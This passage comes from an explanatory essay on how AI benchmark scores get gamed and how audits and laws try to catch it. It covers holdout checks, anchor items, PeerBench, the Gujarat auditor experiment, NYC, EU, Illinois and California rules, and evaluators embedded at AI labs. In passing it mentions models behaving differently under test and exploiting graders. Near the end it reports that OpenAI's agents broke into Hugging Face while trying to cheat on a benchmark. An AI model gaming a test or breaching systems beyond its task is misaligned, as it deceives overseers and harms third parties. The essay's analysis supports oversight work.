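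Epoch AI's main defence was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If OpenAI's models had trained on the other solutions, they should score lower on these 50. The check is sensible but small. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Inflation would have to be about 19 points for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding no gap could therefore rule out wholesale memorisation but not a modest gain.

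Another argument for the arrangement is that someone has to pay mathematicians to write hundreds of hard problems, and AI developers have the money and need the tests. A developer can fund a test without receiving the solutions, however, and OpenAI could easily have promised in writing not to train on them.

A different conflict of interest arises when a company both sells training data and runs tests. Scale AI supplies data to AI developers and publishes the SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions. Wohnig and colleagues note that outsiders can't see how it controls the quality of those questions. Even if no question leaks, if the same specialists write both the test and the data for sale, a customer's model will have trained on material much like the test, unlike its rivals' models. The company also has a commercial reason to create tests on which its customers do well.

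Scale AI answers that it keeps the questions private and lists a model only when the developer is encountering them for the first time. This rule deals with providers that log questions, but not with shared writers or the incentive to please customers. Publishing each developer's commercial relationship with Scale AI beside its score would at least let readers check whether customers do unusually well.

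### Comparing scores from different editions

Replacing test questions makes old and new scores harder to compare. If the best score falls from 75% to 70%, the models may be worse or the new questions may be harder. Exam boards have long dealt with this by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in both editions of a test.

In an invented example, a test keeps 50 anchor items between January and July and replaces the rest. The figures are average percentages.

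| | Anchor items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| January's models | 60 | 60 |
| July's models | 70 | 58 |

July's models scored 10 points higher than January's on the same questions, so they would probably have scored about 70% on January's other items too. They scored 58% on the new items, so those must be about 12 points harder. A July model that scores 66% on the new items is comparable to a January model that scored 78% on the old ones.

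Adding points stops working near the top of the scale, where a July score of 92% would become 104%. Test designers avoid this by adjusting scores in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. On that scale the new items are 0.52 units harder, so 66% becomes 77% and 92% becomes 95%.

Anchor items must stay in use longer than other items, so they are the most likely to leak. If July's models had memorised some of them and averaged 90% instead of 70%, the simple method would make the new items appear 32 points harder. The model that scored 66% would get an adjusted score of 98%. The leak would inflate every July score, including those of models that had never seen the anchors. Auditors should use many anchors and drop any that suddenly become much easier than the rest.

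AI auditors can also test last year's models on this year's questions, which exam boards can't do with last year's candidates. If a model from January scores 60% on the old questions and 48% on the new ones, the new questions are about 12 points harder for it. A stored copy with fixed weights can't have trained on questions written later, so this method doesn't depend on keeping any question secret. It works best with models whose weights are public, because providers withdraw closed models.

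### Generating new questions automatically

Writing questions by hand may be too slow for a test that needs hundreds every month. ArenaBencher, a system by Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, rewrites an existing benchmark instead. For each original question, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the question tests.
2. It writes five new questions and answers that test the same skill.
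3. It checks its own questions and discards any with a wrong answer or a different purpose.
4. Three models from a pool of six attempt the questions that remain.
5. The system keeps the three questions that the models found hardest and uses them as examples for another round.

After three rounds, the hardest question replaces the original. On GSM8K, the score of the best model in the pool fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, and another model's score fell from 74.1% to 26.4%.

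ArenaBencher chooses questions for being hard, so even a model that had never seen GSM8K would do worse on them, and these falls don't measure contamination. Selecting for failure also favours broken questions, since every model fails a question whose answer key is wrong. When three annotators checked 100 of the new maths questions, they judged 96 to be correct and 95 to test the original skill. One faulty question left out a time that the solver needed. A 4% error rate accounts for only a small part of the fall in scores, but it would matter on a test where the best models differ by 2 points.

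The new questions were meant to separate models better, but in the standard setup they separated them slightly less well on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, the models' average distance from the mean score fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points. The pool also biases comparisons between models. Wohnig and colleagues criticise *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert questions, for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed, which penalises those five in any comparison with newer models. Liu and colleagues use the six models in their pool about equally often, so the selection shouldn't disadvantage one of them more than the others, but a model from outside the pool would still have an advantage.

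ArenaBencher is more useful for drafting questions that people then check than for replacing human reviewers. A provider could also run the same method on the original public test and train on thousands of similar questions.

### Testing under exam conditions

Wohnig and colleagues want AI testing to look more like a supervised exam, with models answering unseen questions in a sealed environment under the same conditions. For the fairest score, they would have examiners finish the questions before the model's release and keep them secret. All eligible models would take the test at the same time, and the questions would not be reused.

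Their prototype, PeerBench, shares the work among many question writers:

1. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program, and submits a digest that prevents later changes.
2. Every registered model answers the test once.
3. At least three reviewers see random parts of the test and rate it from −1 to 2.
4. The test joins a pool of live tests. When a test retires, usually because it is the oldest, the platform publishes its questions, answers and reviews.

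Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit and could lose it for misconduct. The weight of a test in the final scores depends on its average rating, q, and its contributor's reputation, r:

weight = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)).

A contributor's reputation is mainly the sum of their past tests' ratings, so it rewards quantity as well as quality. A newcomer's test with a perfect rating of 2 gets a weight of 1.4. If a contributor has a reputation of 200, their test gets a weight of 0.6 when rated 0 and still counts slightly when rated −0.8.

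The digest prevents a contributor from changing a test after submitting it, but not from choosing it unfairly beforehand. A contributor who wants to help one model can try questions on its public service and submit those that it gets right and its rivals get wrong. The designers expect comparisons of contributors' results to expose this and the deposit to discourage it, but they have published no trial that shows whether either works.

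The prototype also lacks some of the controls of a supervised exam. Providers keep their models on their own servers and answer through an ordinary connection, so PeerBench can't tell which model replied. By default it scores a new model as soon as it arrives, on live tests that the same provider's earlier models may already have answered. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may be inflated until those tests are retired. They propose a second track in which every registered model takes the same unseen test at a fixed time. That would be fairer, but it would use up a whole test each time and make developers wait, and scores from different sittings would still be hard to compare.

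The proposal also addresses other objections. Developers could still use retired questions for practice. To reassure people that hidden questions aren't biased, examiners from several institutions would publish statistics on topics and difficulty, then release the questions after use. Fees and public money would cover the costs. These plans are reasonable, but no governance scheme supplies good questions, and finding enough of them is likely to be the hardest part.

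### Which design stops which kind of gaming

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each design works, since nobody has tested them all against the same determined provider. "Different behaviour under test" includes both a model that recognises the test and a provider that gives the auditor a different model. Hiding or replacing questions does little about either. Protection against exploiting the grader comes mostly from using answers that a program can check exactly.

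| Design | Memorised questions | Practice on the test task | Tuning to past scores | Different behaviour under test | Exploiting the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize private set, run offline | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| ARC Prize semi-private set | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| AILuminate hidden prompts | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
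| LiveBench | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Recent repository issues | Strong if newer than the model and offline | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| ArenaBencher | Partial | Weak | Partial if repeated | Weak | Weak |
| PeerBench prototype | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Depends on the contributor |

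## Who audits, what access they get and what gaming costs

Secret or fresh questions protect a test only if someone asks them honestly and reports the answers. An auditor who depends on the provider for business has a reason not to look too hard for gaming. And if a provider loses nothing when it is caught, it has little reason to avoid gaming the test.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

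Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

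Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put a randomly chosen half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
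- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

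Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new rules cut the share of these false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most.

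Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

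The scheme would be harder to run for advanced AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations evaluate leading AI models from the inside. A second team can re-measure a pass rate on a set of tasks, much as an engineer can repeat a pollution reading, but it can't so easily check an auditor's judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate.

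### When gaming pays

Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator punished heavy polluters. For a provider that cares only about money, gaming pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty.

In the lending example, five verification queries gave the auditor a 2% chance of catching the lender. If gaming the audit is worth $10 million to the lender, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it, though a higher chance of detection would lower that figure.

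| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | $500 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 37% | $27 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |

A regulator can therefore make up for weak detection with large penalties, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has and detection methods sometimes flag honest providers. Suppose the method that catches 2% of cheats also flags 1% of honest providers. Gaming then raises the chance of a penalty by only one percentage point, so the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter gaming. With a penalty that large, an honest provider would lose $10 million on average, as much as it could have gained by gaming.

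Lost reputation counts as part of the penalty. If customers would withdraw $200 million of business after a scandal, a $300 million fine would be enough in the 2% case. But if there is only an even chance that the finding becomes public, the expected loss of business falls to $100 million and the fine has to rise to $400 million. An auditor's right to publish therefore affects how large the fine needs to be.

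A gaming gap alone doesn't prove intent, so a penalty that requires such proof is also less likely to apply. A buyer or regulator could act on the gap without proving that anyone cheated, for example by withdrawing the score or requiring a new test.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races.

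The employer chooses the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. They also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the published summary discloses the choice. An employer could therefore comply while choosing a period that makes its results look better.

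In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer has wide discretion to decide whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected a group more than 80% as often as the most favoured group. US employment law uses 80% as a rule of thumb for discrimination. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with bad results could also have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so that mostly good results were published.

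In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

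Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). If the city catches about one violation in 17, the expected fine for a first violation is less than $30. Repeated violations can bring more and larger fines, but the fines are for skipping the audit or the notices. An employer that tuned its tool to pass the audit would face no penalty specifically for that.

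### Powers in Europe and duties in two American states

The European Union's AI Act takes the choice of auditor away from the provider. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts. It can do so when the provider's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information. Its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline, so the provider knows a test is coming.

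Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected fine is at most €12 million, which would deter only modest gaming.

The fines apply to providers that refuse access or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. They would probably apply to a provider that secretly gave the evaluators a special model, but might not apply to one that had trained on a public benchmark and answered every question truthfully.

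Illinois is the first American state to require audits of leading AI developers. California and New York require these companies to disclose safety information but not to have an independent audit, according to Cooley (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028.

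The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. The Act does not provide for random assignment of auditors or for repeat checks.

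The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety duties, including following its own published safety framework, but isn't required to test the model. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this check, which would include training records if they bear on compliance. The Act doesn't mention unannounced tests or require the auditor to confirm which model customers receive.

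The developer must publish the report but can first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that could gain $10 million from a first violation would still profit even if the state was certain to catch it, unless the developer also lost customers. The penalties cover materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith. A score inflated by a shortcut that nobody at the company knew about would therefore probably go unpunished.

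California has instead chosen to regulate auditors. From 2029, under AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), only people on a state registry may offer certain AI audits, and the public can report auditors' misconduct. The registry doesn't assign auditors to companies or give auditors a right to run unannounced tests or inspect training records. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general, but these consequences don't apply to a provider that fools an honest auditor.

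Legislators also weakened one safeguard. Earlier versions banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final version bans them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. A companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that included working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary.

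Anthropic was the first company to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. By 15 October, six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

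Other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrowly defined reviews and need approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was part of Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should evaluate it.

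METR has shown that it will publish an unwelcome verdict. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is a good sign, although a company that chooses its reviewers can drop one at any time. METR (2026) reports that it published reviews of two sections of the next risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

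OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the project, the four groups can see unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Training records of this kind could show whether a model learned to exploit graders, which outsiders can rarely establish.

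Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics don't think OpenAI has delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

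The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about telling an evaluator that a score looked wrong.

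The table compares the four arrangements that give outsiders access to models or internal records.

| | Who selects the auditor | Unannounced tests | Training records | The model customers use | Penalty for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | No, it must request access | On request | On request | Fine if the provider misleads or refuses access |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No provision | If needed to check compliance | No specific check | Fine for some misleading statements |
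| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No stated right, but standing access to internal tools | Broad access | Internal access, without customer data | Bad publicity only |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Scope agreed beforehand | Selected records | Selected models | Bad publicity only |

None of the four has a penalty for gaming itself, though general law may still apply to its consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. In one of them, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The legal risk there comes mainly from the break-in, so a model that cheated without leaving its test environment would be unlikely to prompt a lawsuit.

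### The case for limiting access

Providers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator's laptop is one more place from which someone could steal a model or learn how to get around its safeguards. Anthropic also says some information about its safety work would help malicious users, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Trade secrets are the more contentious reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the details of its architecture because evaluators may work for several competing labs. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the companies had discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working for two labs at once.

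Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by controlling who sees what. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and separate access for each sensitive project, so that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. The METR team at Anthropic also keeps its work from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises. These measures still let auditors see the evidence, but they slow the work down.

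They don't settle what the public may read. The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a problem. For example, if a developer trained on material that closely resembled a benchmark, its training data recipe might be commercially valuable and also explain the score. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor state publicly how far the score was inflated without revealing the recipe.

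An auditor who isn't told a model's architecture can usually still find test items in its training data or cheating in its transcripts. The ban on customer data is a bigger obstacle to detecting gaming, because it stops the auditor from sampling real traffic to check that customers get the audited model. The company could solve this by removing personal details from the sample.

An audit team of six would cost $3 million a year if each person cost $500,000, including overheads. That is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers, which is affordable, although the company's own engineers also have to spend time answering questions. Too small a budget can make an audit less reliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's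 offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of them said that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner. Illinois's SB 315 already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the law. The state could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but the legislature would have to amend the Act.
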